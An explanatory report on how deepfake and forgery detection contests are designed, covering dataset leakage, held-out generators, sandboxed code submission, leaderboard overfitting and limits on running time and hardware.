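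In the 2025 DeepID challenge on forged identity documents, JPEG quality revealed which training images had been altered. The organisers designed 362 imaginary identity cards, printed and scanned them, and altered the scans by swapping faces or replacing text. They gave entrants 786 genuine scans and 1,572 altered ones. Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues report in *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* that one team, Sunlight from Sun Yat-sen University, noticed that the genuine images had a JPEG quality of 95 and the altered ones 75.

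JPEG saves space by rounding off fine detail, and its quality setting, which goes up to 100, controls how much. The rounding leaves a regular pattern that software can measure, so a program that only distinguished quality 75 from quality 95 could have sorted the training cards correctly without examining any faces or dates. Outside the contest, that program would miss forgeries saved at high quality and flag genuine documents from customers whose phones compress images heavily.

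Sunlight, which won both tracks, recompressed its training images at random qualities between 70 and 100 to make the compression setting a weaker clue for its detector. This does not remove the clue entirely, because saving an image again at a higher quality does not restore lost detail. Other teams may have trained on the clue without noticing it.

Matching the real images in training and test also has a drawback. In NTIRE, both sets came from the same three web collections. This makes a drop in score easier to interpret than in the 2022 cup, where the organisers changed the real photographs and the generators together. But NTIRE hardly tested whether detectors would raise false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of photograph, such as medical scans or pictures from a new phone. The later checks on the ASVspoof 5 detectors suggest that changing the real material may reduce performance as much as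 changing the generator.

### Held-out is not the same as unseen

NTIRE entrants could add training data of their own, so a held-out generator was not always unseen.

MICV, the winner, trained on millions of images. They included pictures from open generators such as Qwen-Image, Z-Image and the FLUX series, and others that the team bought or requested from commercial services: Seedream, Kling, GPT-Image and Nano Banana Pro. The public test contained fakes from Nano Banana Pro itself. In the private test, seven of the ten generators came from families that MICV had covered through its own data or the official training set:

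| Private-test generator | Related generator in MICV's training data |
|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro |
| GPT Image 1.5 | GPT-Image |
| Seedream 5 Lite | Seedream |
| Z-Image Turbo | Z-Image |
| FLUX.1 Dev SRPO | FLUX series |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | earlier Stable Diffusion versions |
| Kandinsky 5 | Kandinsky 2 and 3 |

The other three were HiDream, ImageGen-4 Ultra and Grok Imagine. MICV also used large public datasets, which may have contained images from these or related generators. Its AUC of 0.9969 on unaltered private images therefore measures how well a detector handles new versions of mostly familiar generators. This is a realistic test, since a company running a detector can also buy images from commercial services. The score is much weaker evidence of how a detector would handle a completely new kind of generator.

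Access to commercial generators does not seem to have decided the contest, however. Ant International tied with MICV after making its own extra fakes with only open models (LongCat-Image, Z-Image and two versions of Qwen-Image), though it too used public datasets that may have included commercial output. Reagvis Labs trained only on the official data, so the commercial generators were probably unseen by its detector, which scored 0.9481 on unaltered private images. Extra data explains only part of the gap between Reagvis Labs and the leaders, because the leaders also used much larger models.

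INTSIG, which came fourth, trained on half of the validation images from one public benchmark for image detectors and on the test set of another. Test material that organisers publish after a contest or study can become training data for the next one, so even a carefully managed held-out set stays unseen only for a while.

Entrants can also learn about the held-out transformations. Gushchin and colleagues used a different set in each split so that teams could not tune to particular ones. TeleAI-TeleGuard, the third-placed team, inspected the validation images and then added three distortions to its training: speckle noise, a colour cast and moiré, a wavy interference pattern. The team had no labels for the validation images at that stage, but the distortions were visible without them. It reported that the additions matched the target data better. This could help only in part, because the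 test splits included transformations that the validation images lacked.

ASVspoof 5 dealt with the problem through two sets of rules. In the closed condition, teams could train only on the contest's data. In the open condition, they could also use other data and large models pre-trained on speech, provided that nothing overlapped with the test speakers or recordings. The organisers banned one popular speech dataset because it included people whose voices were in the test. They also removed from the test anyone who appeared in another dataset that many pre-trained models had been trained on.

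| | Closed condition | Open condition |
|---|---|---|
| Best equal error rate | 8.61% | 2.59% |
| Team T45, which entered both | 14.33% | 2.59% |
| Fakes from MaryTTS | the hardest to detect | among the easiest to detect |

In the closed condition, the held-out generators are close to unseen, so scores are better evidence that a detector generalises to new generators. Detectors in the open condition are closer to what a company would install. Neither condition's rules were enforced automatically, because teams ran their own detectors and sent in scores. A team that had trained on forbidden data would be hard to catch, except through its system description.

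Organisers can keep a generator unseen by using one that nobody outside has. One of the ASVspoof 5 test generators was a voice-conversion system that a contributor had built in-house, and contributors did not share their working material with entrants. Even so, the development set contained another in-house system of the same general type. Building a private generator also takes more work than renting a commercial one, and attackers may be more likely to use commercial ones.

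### Fakes from rival entrants

Some contests recruit people to make fakes that are meant to get past detectors, because people who spread fakes have a reason to disguise them. An organiser who runs a commercial generator on a list of prompts has no particular reason to do so.

In the 2021 DeepFake Game Competition, some teams made face-swapped images and others built detectors. The organisers tested the detectors on the rival teams' images and later released those images for other researchers to use.

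NIST built its GenAI evaluation around the same idea. Under the image plan from NIST (2025), a team could enter as a generator team, as a discriminator team (one that builds a detector) or as both. Generator teams sent in their images, and NIST reviewed them for problems such as inappropriate content. NIST then passed them to the discriminator teams, together with images of its own, photographs and frames from films or videos. Each discriminator team ran its own detector and returned a number between 0 and 1 for every image. The training rules were much like those of NIST's 2026 text challenge, but here the teams held the test images and had to agree not to train on them.

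The same metrics score both detectors and generators. An AUC near 1 means the detector did well and the generators did badly, and an AUC of 0.5 or less means the opposite. NIST also planned to use the Brier score, which measures how far a detector's outputs are from the right answers. For AI-generated images, the right answer is 1, so the score is the average of (p − 1)², where p is the detector's output for each image. If a detector gives three fakes outputs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.81, and the score is about 0.33. Discriminator teams want this score near 0, and generator teams want it near 1. NIST calculates a separate Brier score for the real images, which shows whether a detector raises false alarms but doesn't directly measure the generator teams' work.

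Rival entrants can build generators specifically to fool the detectors, using tricks that the organisers did not think of. But organisers lose much of their control over the test. They cannot easily give every generator the same prompts, image sizes and compression, and each team's software may leave its own identifiable traces in the images. The difficulty also depends on who enters, so a lower average detector score one year may mean only that stronger generator teams took part. A team that enters both a generator and a detector has an advantage when detecting its own images, unless the organisers exclude them from that team's score.

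Scoring generator teams only on evasion can also reward them for adding so much noise to an image that no detector recognises it as fake and no person believes it. NIST's 2026 text challenge guards against this by having human readers rate how believable each text is.

In NIST's image plan, generator teams submit their images before discriminator teams run detectors on them, so the generator teams cannot adapt their images to those detectors within a round. Further rounds would let each side respond to the other, as happens outside contests.

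As a compromise, the ASVspoof 5 organisers let invited contributors tune their fakes against trial detectors, but kept control of the speakers, the real recordings and the compression. The resulting fakes may be hard mainly for detectors like those in the trials. Two of the trial designs, RawNet2 and AASIST, were also the baselines that the organisers gave entrants to beat, and AASIST had an equal error rate of 29.12% on the test. The tuning may explain part of that poor result, so AASIST was easier to beat than its earlier record suggested. Most of the best entries in the open condition used large pre-trained speech models, which the contributors had not tuned against, and the leading entry had an error rate of 2.59%.

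## Why do organisers run the entrants' code, and how much feedback do they give?

A held-out generator is a fair test only while entrants can't see its output. If entrants can download the test items, they can work on them in private until the deadline, and the organisers see only their answers. With code submission, the organisers run the entrants' code on their own machines, so the items stay hidden. Most organisers still tell entrants how well they are doing during the competition, and these scores reveal some information about the hidden answers.

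### What entrants can do with the test items

The most obvious trick is to label the items by hand. At ten seconds an image, one person can label 1,000 images in under three hours. The person doesn't have to be better than the detector overall, because the entrant can correct only the answers where the person spots something the detector missed, such as a badly merged hairline.

Entrants can also train on the test items without having the labels, by treating their detector's most confident answers as correct. This technique, called pseudo-labelling, adapts the detector to the generators in the test, so they are no longer unseen.

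An entrant could also send the items to an outside service. A reverse image search might find the original photograph, and a commercial detector might supply the answer. The ranking would then partly reflect the quality of those services.

Running the code on the organisers' machines with the network switched off prevents all of this, but not everything an entrant might try.

| What an entrant might do | Does running the code offline prevent it? |
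|---|---|
| Label the test items by hand | Yes |
| Train on the test items before submitting | Yes |
| Send the test items to an outside service | Yes |
| Write a program that adapts to the test items while it runs | Only if it gets one item at a time and cannot store anything |
| Collect fakes in advance from generators likely to be in the test | No |
| Work out answers from the scores | No |

A program that receives the whole test set at once can compare the items with one another, or even train on its own guesses at their labels, before it answers. NIST largely prevents this in its contest for tools that detect backdoors in AI models. Its server runs each entrant's container on one model file at a time, with no network connection, and the container must return the probability that somebody tampered with the model. If the container gives no answer, for example because it runs out of computing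 time, NIST records a probability of 0.5.

Organisers also keep test data secret for reasons that have little to do with cheating. The US Department of Homeland Security tests identity-checking software on genuine and counterfeit documents (Singal, 2026, *Inside DHS's RIVR*), and it could hardly post either kind online. The SAFE contest on edited images ran on Dyff, a platform for testing AI systems on private data. Keeping the data inside the platform also extends its useful life, because nobody can train a system on it, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

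In its ordinary contests, Kaggle releases the whole test set without marking which items belong to the public split and which to the private one. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* explains that in Kaggle's newer "Code competitions", entrants get only a few sample items and submit a program, and Kaggle swaps in the real test set when the program runs.

### How an entry passes through the SAFE pipeline

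For the SAFE contests on audio and video, each team created a private repository (an online folder) on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The team put its trained detector there with a script to read the test files and write the answers to a file. The organisers set no other limits on the folder's contents. To enter, the team gave the organisers' software permission to read the folder.

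Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection*, list what happened next in the video contest:

1. The platform installed the software that the entry needed.
2. It cut off network access.
3. It loaded the team's model and the hidden videos.
4. It ran the team's script, collected the file of answers and scored it.

Installation happens first, while the machine holds no test data, because it usually requires an internet connection and can involve running code that the entrant chose. The organisers then cut the network before the hidden videos arrive, so that a program cannot copy the test data out or pass the videos to an outside service.

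A program could also leak data through its error messages, for instance by printing a description of each clip and then crashing. The audio contest's organisers prevented this by withholding detailed error messages. The video contest's organisers had a language model, Qwen3, read the logs and give teams feedback on errors. This helps teams fix ordinary bugs, and a summary probably reveals less about the test data than a raw log would.

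The Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI) restricted the containers further in its contest on edited images. Under its rules, programs ran without administrator rights, and the file system was read-only except for a temporary folder limited to 100 mebibytes. These limits leave a program little scope to store test images or interfere with the machine it runs on.

These restrictions can also break honest entries. Many popular AI software packages write temporary files to the user's home folder, which DSRI's containers did not have. One feature of PyTorch, a widely used package for building neural networks, crashed because it could not find a name for the user's account. DSRI gave entrants the commands for testing a container on their own computers with the network off and the disk locked.

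Organisers can test entrants' code without reading it. In the video contest, the platform fetched and ran each model automatically, and the organisers had no access to the code or the models. Boutros, Caldeira and colleagues, in *Synthetic Realities and Data in Biometric Analysis and Security*, promised the same for the contest on edited images, to protect entrants' intellectual property. A company can therefore enter a commercial detector without showing rivals or academics how it works.

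### Predictions first, code afterwards

Running every entry takes a lot of computation. The video contest allowed each entry up to 20,000 seconds, so its 600 or more entries could have taken one machine almost 139 days. Two contests in 2026 collected predictions from all teams and planned to run only the leading teams' programs.

*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on photographs of faces, from the same workshop as the contest on AI-generated images. The fakes were either face swaps or reenactments, which give a person a different expression or pose. The organisers damaged the images with noise, blur, compression and similar effects.

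The contest had 337 participants and 57 submissions to the final leaderboard. Teams received 1,000 labelled training images and 100 unlabelled validation images. The organisers could not stop anyone from labelling the validation images by hand, so they kept the set small to limit how much this would help.

They then released 1,000 public test images 24 hours before the deadline and allowed one submission per team, so no team could use its score to improve its detector. The short deadline gave weaker protection, since a day is long enough to label 1,000 images by hand, or to pseudo-label them and train a little more. Hopf and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out hand-labelling here either.

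For this reason, the organisers also collected every team's code and trained models, and ran the top seven entries on another 1,000 images that no entrant had seen. AUC scores on this private set decided the order of those seven teams.

| Final rank | Team | Public test | Private test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ShallowReal | 0.9218 | 0.9168 | −0.0050 |
| 2 | INTSIG | 0.8901 | 0.8824 | −0.0077 |
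| 3 | AntInternational | 0.9234 | 0.8691 | −0.0543 |
| 4 | HCMUS-Aqua | 0.8775 | 0.8523 | −0.0252 |
| 5 | acvlab | 0.8461 | 0.8007 | −0.0454 |
| 6 | Reagvis Lab | 0.8430 | 0.7934 | −0.0496 |
| 7 | Hit Virlab | 0.8418 | 0.7620 | −0.0798 |

AntInternational led on the public test but came third on the private one. Its public lead over ShallowReal was only 0.0016 in AUC. An AUC near 0.92 typically varies by about 0.009 with the choice of 1,000 images, so the two teams were effectively tied. AntInternational's AUC fell by 0.054 on the private test, which is too large a drop for that variation to explain.

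The drop does not prove that AntInternational trained on the public test images, because the private test was also harder. It added one method of making fakes and two unusual kinds of damage, and all seven teams scored lower on it. AntInternational's detector may have handled one of these additions badly. The ranking hardly changed, and the other six teams kept the same relative order, so Hopf and colleagues did not suspect any team of training on the test.

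The organisers could have settled the question with another private set, made in exactly the same way as the public one. A detector trained on the public images would have scored lower on this set than on the public one, while a detector that had not seen them would have scored about the same on both. Any further drop on the harder set would then have measured the effect of the new fakes and damage.

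The other contest, the FREUID Challenge 2026 on forged identity documents, had 266 teams. Microblink, a company that sells identity-checking software, ran it on Kaggle. According to Microblink's *The FREUID Challenge 2026*, teams ran their detectors on their own machines and uploaded predictions, and a public leaderboard updated with every submission. To protect the final ranking, the company asked teams to freeze their detectors before it released the private images. Microblink's *Post-submission verification* sets out the plan:

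1. By 13 July, each team had to have its code in a public repository that records every change. Microblink would then release the private test images.
2. Until 15 July, teams could run their detectors on those images and upload the answers, but could not change the model or the training code.
3. By the same deadline, teams that wanted a prize had to post a link to their code, a technical report and a container that could reproduce their answers.
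4. Between 15 and 24 July, Microblink would run the containers without network access and compare the results with the uploaded answers.

Teams that failed to supply a working package would lose any prize and any invitation to the live final, whatever their rank.

This plan deals well with hand-labelling, because hand-corrected answers will not match what the container produces. It deals less well with training on the private images. Microblink said it would check each repository's history for forbidden changes, but teams could keep the model's weights, the numbers a detector learns in training, outside the repository and repackage their containers after the freeze. A team could therefore have swapped in retrained weights without any change appearing in the code. Organisers can prevent this by asking each team to submit a digital fingerprint of its weights file before the images come out,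 since even a small change to the file gives a different fingerprint. Microblink did not require this.

The checks take the organisers little work. D'elia reports in *What We Learned from the First FREUID Challenge* that the competition received more than 4,100 submissions, but the organiser, Microblink, needed to run only those in contention for a prize. Microblink had expected about 20 teams, so the rule that prizewinners must publish their code did not keep people from entering, though it may have put off companies with detectors to sell.

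### What entrants can learn from their scores

Even when the test items never leave the organisers' machines, a team that submits many times can get too high a score by keeping its luckiest entry. The size of this effect depends on the standard error, which is the typical difference between a detector's test score and its true accuracy due to the chance selection of test items. For a detector with true accuracy p on a test of n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.8 and n = 5,000, it is √(0.16/5,000), or about 0.57 percentage points.

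If a team submits k equally good entries, the best score will exceed their true accuracy, on average, by at most about the standard error times √(2 ln k), where ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 entries, √(2 ln 100) is about 3.03, so the average excess is at most about 1.7 points.

Let s be the standard error, and let M be the largest of the k chance errors, each of which roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0. For any positive number t, e^(tM) is at most the sum of the k values of e^(t × error), and each of those values averages e^(t²s²/2). The average of M is therefore at most (ln k)/t + ts²/2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2 ln k)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln k).

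The table gives this upper limit for a detector that is right 80% of the time.

| Number of equally good entries | Test of 1,000 items | Test of 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points | 2.1 points |

A larger test helps more than a stricter limit on entries. Going from 1,000 items to 5,000 cuts the error by more than half, while going from 1,000 entries to 100 cuts it by less than a fifth. The actual error is also usually smaller than its upper limit, averaging about 1.4 points for 100 independent entries and 5,000 items. A team's entries are rarely independent, because successive versions of a detector tend to make the same mistakes.

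An entrant who uses the scores to build new entries can inflate their apparent accuracy more than one who only picks their best-scoring entry. On a 1,000-item test, picking the best of 100 sets of coin-flip answers raises apparent accuracy by at most 4.8 points, whereas the majority-vote attack described earlier raises it by about 10.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder limits such attacks. On a test of 5,000 items, ignoring constant factors, the worst-case error on an ordinary leaderboard is about 0.14 after 100 submissions and 0.45 after 1,000. With the Ladder, it is about 0.10 and 0.11. These bounds assume the most determined attacker, so the errors with honest teams should be much smaller.

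#### Limits on submissions

Most organisers use a simpler method, a cap on the number of submissions. The SAFE audio contest allowed five a day and the video contest allowed three. A team could have submitted 350 times in the 70 days of the audio contest's first round, but the 12 teams made only a little over 700 submissions in total, about 60 each. The cap therefore probably did little to restrain a typical team. Its main use was to stop anyone from submitting hundreds of files in a day to work out the answers.

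ISPL scored nine points higher on the speech generators it had feedback on than on the others, and luck in choosing its best entry cannot explain much of that gap. If ISPL had made 60 equally good entries in Task 1, keeping the one with the highest public score would have raised that score by at most about 1.7 points.

The results on real clips are some evidence against heavy tuning. Teams could see scores for 10 of the 21 sources of real speech. ISPL's balanced accuracy averaged 0.86 on those 10 and 0.89 on the 11 without feedback, the reverse of what tuning would produce. Across teams, Trapeznikov and colleagues saw no clear difference between the two groups.

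A private split protects the final ranking only if it excludes the items on which teams received scores. In both SAFE contests, the private split included the whole public split along with the withheld material, so any benefit from tuning to the public scores carried over into the final ranking. This did not change the winner of the first audio task, as ISPL still averaged 0.82 on the generators without feedback, against about 0.74 for the next two teams.

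The rule for choosing each team's final entry also matters. In a forum thread on the contest platform DrivenData, *Will there be a hidden private test set or the final ranking*, an organiser said the platform would automatically pick each team's best entry. One entrant took this to mean the entry that scored best on the hidden items, and objected that it would reward "unnecessary seed-changing submissions". A seed is the number that sets the random choices in training, so changing it gives a slightly different detector of about the same quality. The organiser replied that teams could make only three submissions a day.

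If the entrant was right, the cap on submissions would not solve the problem. Three submissions a day for two months is 180 entries, and with 5,000 hidden items and 80% accuracy, the highest-scoring one could overstate its quality by up to 1.8 points. Hiding the scores from teams does not help when the platform picks the highest-scoring entry. Teams cannot gain this way if they have to name their final entry before the private scores come out.

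#### Scores without names

In the SAFE contests, entrants saw an overall score and a score for each public source, but the organisers removed the sources' names.

This feedback told teams that they had a weakness but not what it was. In the first audio task, one public source was a collection of Arabic speech, on which ISPL's balanced accuracy was 0.62. That figure is the average of the share of fakes ISPL caught and the share of real Arabic clips it correctly labelled as real. ISPL caught 79% of the fakes, so it must have labelled only about 45% of the real Arabic clips correctly. By the same calculation, Viper-Purdue labelled about 2% of them correctly. Both teams could see a poor score for an unnamed source, but had no way to know that they needed more Arabic recordings in their training data.

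If the organisers had named the source, teams could easily have added Arabic speech and raised their scores, and users with Arabic recordings to check would have benefited. But the test would then have measured how well teams fix known gaps. With the names hidden, the result shows that a detector can treat most genuine speech in one language as fake, a failure that a user might meet without warning.

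Scores for single sources are also much noisier than overall scores, because each source had only 200 clips. If a detector classifies 80% of a source's clips correctly, that score has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the highest score among 50 equally good entries could be up to eight points above the entry's true accuracy. A team that worked on its lowest-scoring source would partly be reacting to chance.

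#### How much overfitting there is in practice

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which predates most of the contests discussed here, compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred ordinary Kaggle contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting. This agrees with Blum and Hardt's check of a single contest.

But Kaggle usually splits its test items into public and private sets at random, so both sets contain the same kinds of material, and a detector tuned to one should do about as well on the other. When organisers put different generators in each set, a team can tune its detector to the public generators and gain nothing on the private ones. The Kaggle results provide little evidence about this risk.

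They also do not cover developers who test privately and publish only their best result, which Singh and colleagues documented on Chatbot Arena. By the formula above, the best of Meta's 27 variants there could on average have scored up to 2.6 standard errors too high, even if all were equally good. In a contest, a cap on submissions and a separate final test limit this advantage. On Chatbot Arena, the public result was the score the developer had chosen to publish.

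### What secrecy costs

The first drawback is that entrants cannot look at their mistakes. A team whose detector calls a real clip fake would normally listen to the clip, notice a hum or an unusual accent, and look for similar clips to train on. In the SAFE contests, a team saw only a lower score. Researchers who want to learn why detectors fail have to look at their own data and guess.

Entrants also cannot check a fully hidden test for the organisers' mistakes. The team that noticed the JPEG giveaway in the DeepID contest could do so only because it had the images. If a hidden test has the same flaw, no entrant can find it, and a program that relies on the flaw may score well without anyone learning why.

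Outsiders cannot repeat the test either. In the SAFE audio paper, one table gives JAIST-HIS a balanced accuracy of 0.68 on the first task and Anon_Peking 0.74, while a table of results by generator swaps the two figures. The columns in the by-generator table are probably swapped, because the second-round results agree with the other table. A reader with the clips and programs could check this in an afternoon. This error is harmless, but without them outsiders also couldn't check an error that changed the winner.

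Organisers can reduce these drawbacks by publishing the test set when they retire it. Developers could then train on it, so the organisers would have to build a new one for the next contest.

The last drawback comes from the SAFE organisers' decision not to see the models. Code submission does not require this, since Hopf and colleagues collected their entrants' code and Microblink asked prizewinners to publish theirs. The SAFE organisers had to rely on what teams chose to tell them, which made it hard to explain why some detectors did better. In the audio contest, ISPL had trained on more datasets than any other team that described its data, but Trapeznikov and colleagues call this only anecdotal evidence that wider training data helps. In the video contest, not every team shared its method, so the organisers' comparison of training data and designs is incomplete.

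It also left the organisers unsure what they had measured. In the audio contest, most teams' results differed only modestly between public and private generators. Trapeznikov and colleagues suggest that either the detectors generalise or the teams had already trained on fakes from the private generators. Several of those generators, such as OpenAI's, were open to anyone, so a team could have trained on their output by chance, and the organisers could not tell whether any had.

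The organisers could have separated scores on familiar generators from scores on new ones without asking for any code, by having each team list the generators in its training data. A company may not want to reveal even that, but the list gives away much less than a trained model does.

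## What do limits on time and hardware change?

Organisers who run entrants' code must also decide how much computing each entry may use. They usually limit the running time and specify the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of a neural network's arithmetic. A detector that needs more memory than the GPU has will crash unless its builders redesign it.

Shifts, a contest in which programs must report how uncertain they are about each prediction, allows 800 milliseconds per input. Its *Challenge rules* justify the limit on the grounds that the organisers pay for every run and that many practical uses leave little time or memory. The limit is also meant to help entrants who lack large computers.

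Equal conditions are harder to achieve because these limits apply when a detector runs, not when it is trained. MICV, the winner of the NTIRE 2026 contest on AI-generated images, trained its detector for about eight hours on 32 powerful NVIDIA GPUs (A100s). A cap on running time would not have reduced that advantage. A team with a lot of computing power can also train a big model and then train a smaller one to copy its outputs, a technique called knowledge distillation.

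Time limits also make cheating harder, because a program has less time to adapt to the hidden items while it runs. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), the plan for a contest in predicting how well neural networks will do on new data, lists time limits among its precautions, along with cutting off internet access. In that contest, an entry that ran over time received the minimum score of 0. Shifts leaves such entries off the leaderboard.

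### Seconds per item

Dividing the time limit by the number of test items gives the average time a detector may spend on each. The table includes two contests from 2020 for comparison.

| Contest | GPU | Time limit | Items per run | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video and Image Processing Cup 2022 | 16 GB | 1 hour | 5,000 images | 0.72 |
| SAFE audio 2025, Tasks 1 and 3 | T4, 16 GB | 10,000 seconds | 6,800 clips | 1.5 |
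| SAFE audio 2025, Task 2 | T4, 16 GB | 10,000 seconds | 9,140 clips | 1.1 |
| SAFE video 2025, Task 1 | L40S, 48 GB | 20,000 seconds | 2,364 videos | 8.5 |
| SAFE video 2025, Task 2 | L40S, 48 GB | 20,000 seconds | 2,268 videos | 8.8 |
| DeepID 2025 | RTX 3090, 24 GB | none fixed | 1,385 imaginary cards; 20,000 real documents | no limit |
| DeeperForensics 2020 | V100, 16 GB | 7.5 hours | 3,000 videos | 9 |
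| Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge | V100 | 90 hours | 10,000 videos | 32 |

The SAFE figures assume that each run covered all the items in one task. For video, Trapeznikov and colleagues also give a total of 6,000 samples, more than the 4,632 in the two tasks together. Even if a single run had covered all 6,000 videos, it would have had 3.3 seconds for each.

SAFE set a tighter time limit for audio than for video. The audio clips in Task 1 add up to about 27 hours, so a detector had to process them almost ten times faster than playback. In the video contest, a detector could take about as long as the video lasted.

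A generous time limit may affect hardly anyone. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) reports that most entries in Facebook's contest finished all 10,000 videos within 10 of the 90 hours allowed, or about 3.6 seconds per video. The limit probably served mainly to stop programs that had hung. *DeeperForensics Challenge 2020 on Real-World Face Forgery Detection* (2021) describes another contest on face forgeries, whose organisers gave each team one V100 GPU. They allowed two runs of up to 7.5 hours each, according to the survey *Countering Malicious DeepFakes* (2021).

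The DeepID organisers used fixed hardware and recorded running times without setting a strict limit. On the contest's website, *The Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* (2025), they warned that they might stop programs that did not use the GPU, and they treated a run of more than two hours on the 1,385 imaginary cards as a sign of this. One entry in the localisation track, where programs mark the altered pixels, came fourth despite taking eight and a half hours on those cards and more than eleven and a half on the real documents.

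When entrants run their detectors themselves, the deadline can loosely limit how much computing they use. Hopf and colleagues' contest on photographs of faces allowed 24 hours for 1,000 test images, so a team with one machine could spend up to 86 seconds on each image, and a team with ten machines could use ten times as much computing time.

### Which NTIRE entries would have fitted?

In the NTIRE 2026 contest on AI-generated images, teams ran their own models and sent in scores. Gushchin and colleagues mention no limit on time or memory in their account of it, and the entries varied greatly in size.

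Ant International, which effectively tied for first place, combined two 7-billion-parameter models. Together they used 78.25 GB of GPU memory and processed 2.21 images a second on one A100. Reagvis Labs, in seventh place, used six smaller models and loaded them one at a time, which kept its peak memory below 4 GB. UESTC, in sixth, averaged four models and needed about 10 GB.

| Team | Peak memory | Fits 16 GB? | Fits 24 GB? | Fits 48 GB? | Time for 5,000 images |
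|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant International | 78.25 GB | No | No | No | 38 minutes (A100) |
| UESTC | about 10 GB | Yes | Yes | Yes | not given |
| Reagvis Labs | under 4 GB | Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 or 103 minutes (H100) |

Ant International's detector would have needed too much memory for every contest listed above that has a hardware limit. Its speed would not have ruled it out. On an A100, it would have finished the Video and Image Processing Cup's 5,000 images well within the hour.

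The team could probably have reduced its memory use. At two bytes per parameter, a common setting, each 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB, or 28 GB for both. The two would fit on the 48 GB card used for SAFE video, with 20 GB left for processing images. On DeepID's 24 GB card, the team would have had to load them one at a time. On a 16 GB card, a single model would leave only 2 GB of working space.

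Reagvis Labs has the opposite problem, because its detector needs little memory but may be too slow. The listed times for its six models add up to about 0.155 seconds per image on an H100, a faster GPU than the A100. But the team runs each model on eight altered versions of every image, such as crops and blurred copies, and averages the answers. If the listed times are for one version, the total is 1.24 seconds per image, over the cup's limit of 0.72. An older 16 GB card would be slower still.

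These figures don't show who would have won NTIRE under a 16 GB limit, because Gushchin and colleagues don't report memory use for MICV, whose detector combined six models. The two entries known to fit within that limit had AUCs on transformed images more than 0.10 below Ant International's. Model size explains only part of that gap, because the teams also used different training data.

### Do slower detectors do better?

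Cozzolino and colleagues found only a weak correlation between running time and accuracy in the 2022 cup. They plotted the score of every submitted program against its time to process 10,000 images, the two test sets combined. Some programs that scored around 90% had very different running times.

University Federico II of Naples and NVIDIA report that Megatron took 91 minutes to process 10,000 images, Sherlock took 74 and FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg took 29. These times come to 0.55, 0.44 and 0.17 seconds per image, all within the limit. Megatron was the slowest and the most accurate, but Sherlock took two and a half times as long as FAU and was clearly less accurate on undisclosed generators.

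The limit may have weakened the correlation by excluding programs that needed much more than 0.72 seconds per image. The remaining programs also varied widely in quality for other reasons, such as training data, which would hide a modest benefit from extra computation.

The SAFE video contest allowed far more time and produced a clearer trend. Trapeznikov and colleagues found that detectors that ran longer generally had higher AUCs, and they suggest that the slower ones had more parameters. There were exceptions, such as two teams from Sungkyunkwan University, LEmma and DX, that reached the same AUC although LEmma's detector was much faster. All entries ran on the same type of GPU, so differences in hardware cannot explain the difference in speed. However, the times came from the entrants' own scripts, and some teams may have counted steps that others left out, such as loading a video.

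DeepID has the most detailed record. The table shows its running times, converted to seconds per item, for the six teams that beat the baseline at detecting altered documents. The baseline was TruFor, an existing forgery detector that the organisers gave to entrants.

| Team | Imaginary cards: seconds each | Imaginary cards: F1 | Real documents: seconds each | Real documents: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
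| Sunlight | 1.13 | 0.991 | 0.33 | 0.719 |
| Incode | 1.97 | 0.868 | 0.75 | 0.753 |
| AG | 2.45 | 0.958 | 0.26 | 0.711 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 2.22 | 0.712 | 0.24 | 0.788 |
| Hardik | 2.58 | 0.839 | 0.26 | 0.658 |
| Reagvis | 3.00 | 0.816 | 0.40 | 0.663 |
| TruFor (baseline) | 1.94 | 0.807 | 0.21 | 0.662 |

On each test set, the fastest of the six teams also had the highest F1, but it was a different team on each set. Korshunov and colleagues note that every leading team except Sunlight built on TruFor or used it directly. The teams' times therefore partly reflect how much they added to TruFor, and the additions did not reliably help.

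A figure such as 0.72 seconds per item does not carry over from one contest to another. TruFor took nine times as long on an imaginary card as on a real document, probably because the card scans were larger files. The cup's organisers set their rate for images of 200 by 200 pixels, and at that rate all six teams would have run out of time on the imaginary cards.

VISION's entry in the localisation track nearly isolates the effect of image size. The team ran TruFor on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, while the baseline used 512 by 512. Combined F1 rose from 0.616 to 0.700, a worthwhile gain for a 30% increase in time on the real documents, from 70 to 91 minutes.

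But the times are imprecise. Two other entries in the detection track, Deepakto and LatentVibesOnly, have exactly the same reported F1 scores as the baseline on both test sets, so they were almost certainly the same detector. Deepakto took 70 minutes on the real documents, like the baseline, and LatentVibesOnly took 86. Run times can therefore differ by 23% without any change in the detector's answers, and VISION's extra time is only slightly larger than that.

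Recorded times are still more reliable than descriptions. Korshunov and colleagues write that Reagvis's additions to TruFor had a "negligible runtime overhead", but in their results Reagvis took 132 minutes on the real documents and the baseline took 70.

### What a limit does to the ranking

A limit can decide who wins. If the 2022 organisers had allowed 30 minutes per 5,000 images instead of an hour, Megatron and Sherlock would both have run over, at about 46 and 37 minutes. Of the three, only FAU, at about 15 minutes, would have finished in time. The other two might have built faster versions, but perhaps less accurate ones.

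A limit can also exclude an entry by chance. At 0.72 seconds per item, a DeepID entry would have had four hours to process the 20,000 real documents. Incode's entry took four hours and ten minutes, so it would have lost its second place in the detection track. It would have exceeded the limit by only 4%, while running times for what was apparently the same detector differed by 23% between runs. Organisers can avoid this by rerunning entries that narrowly miss the limit.

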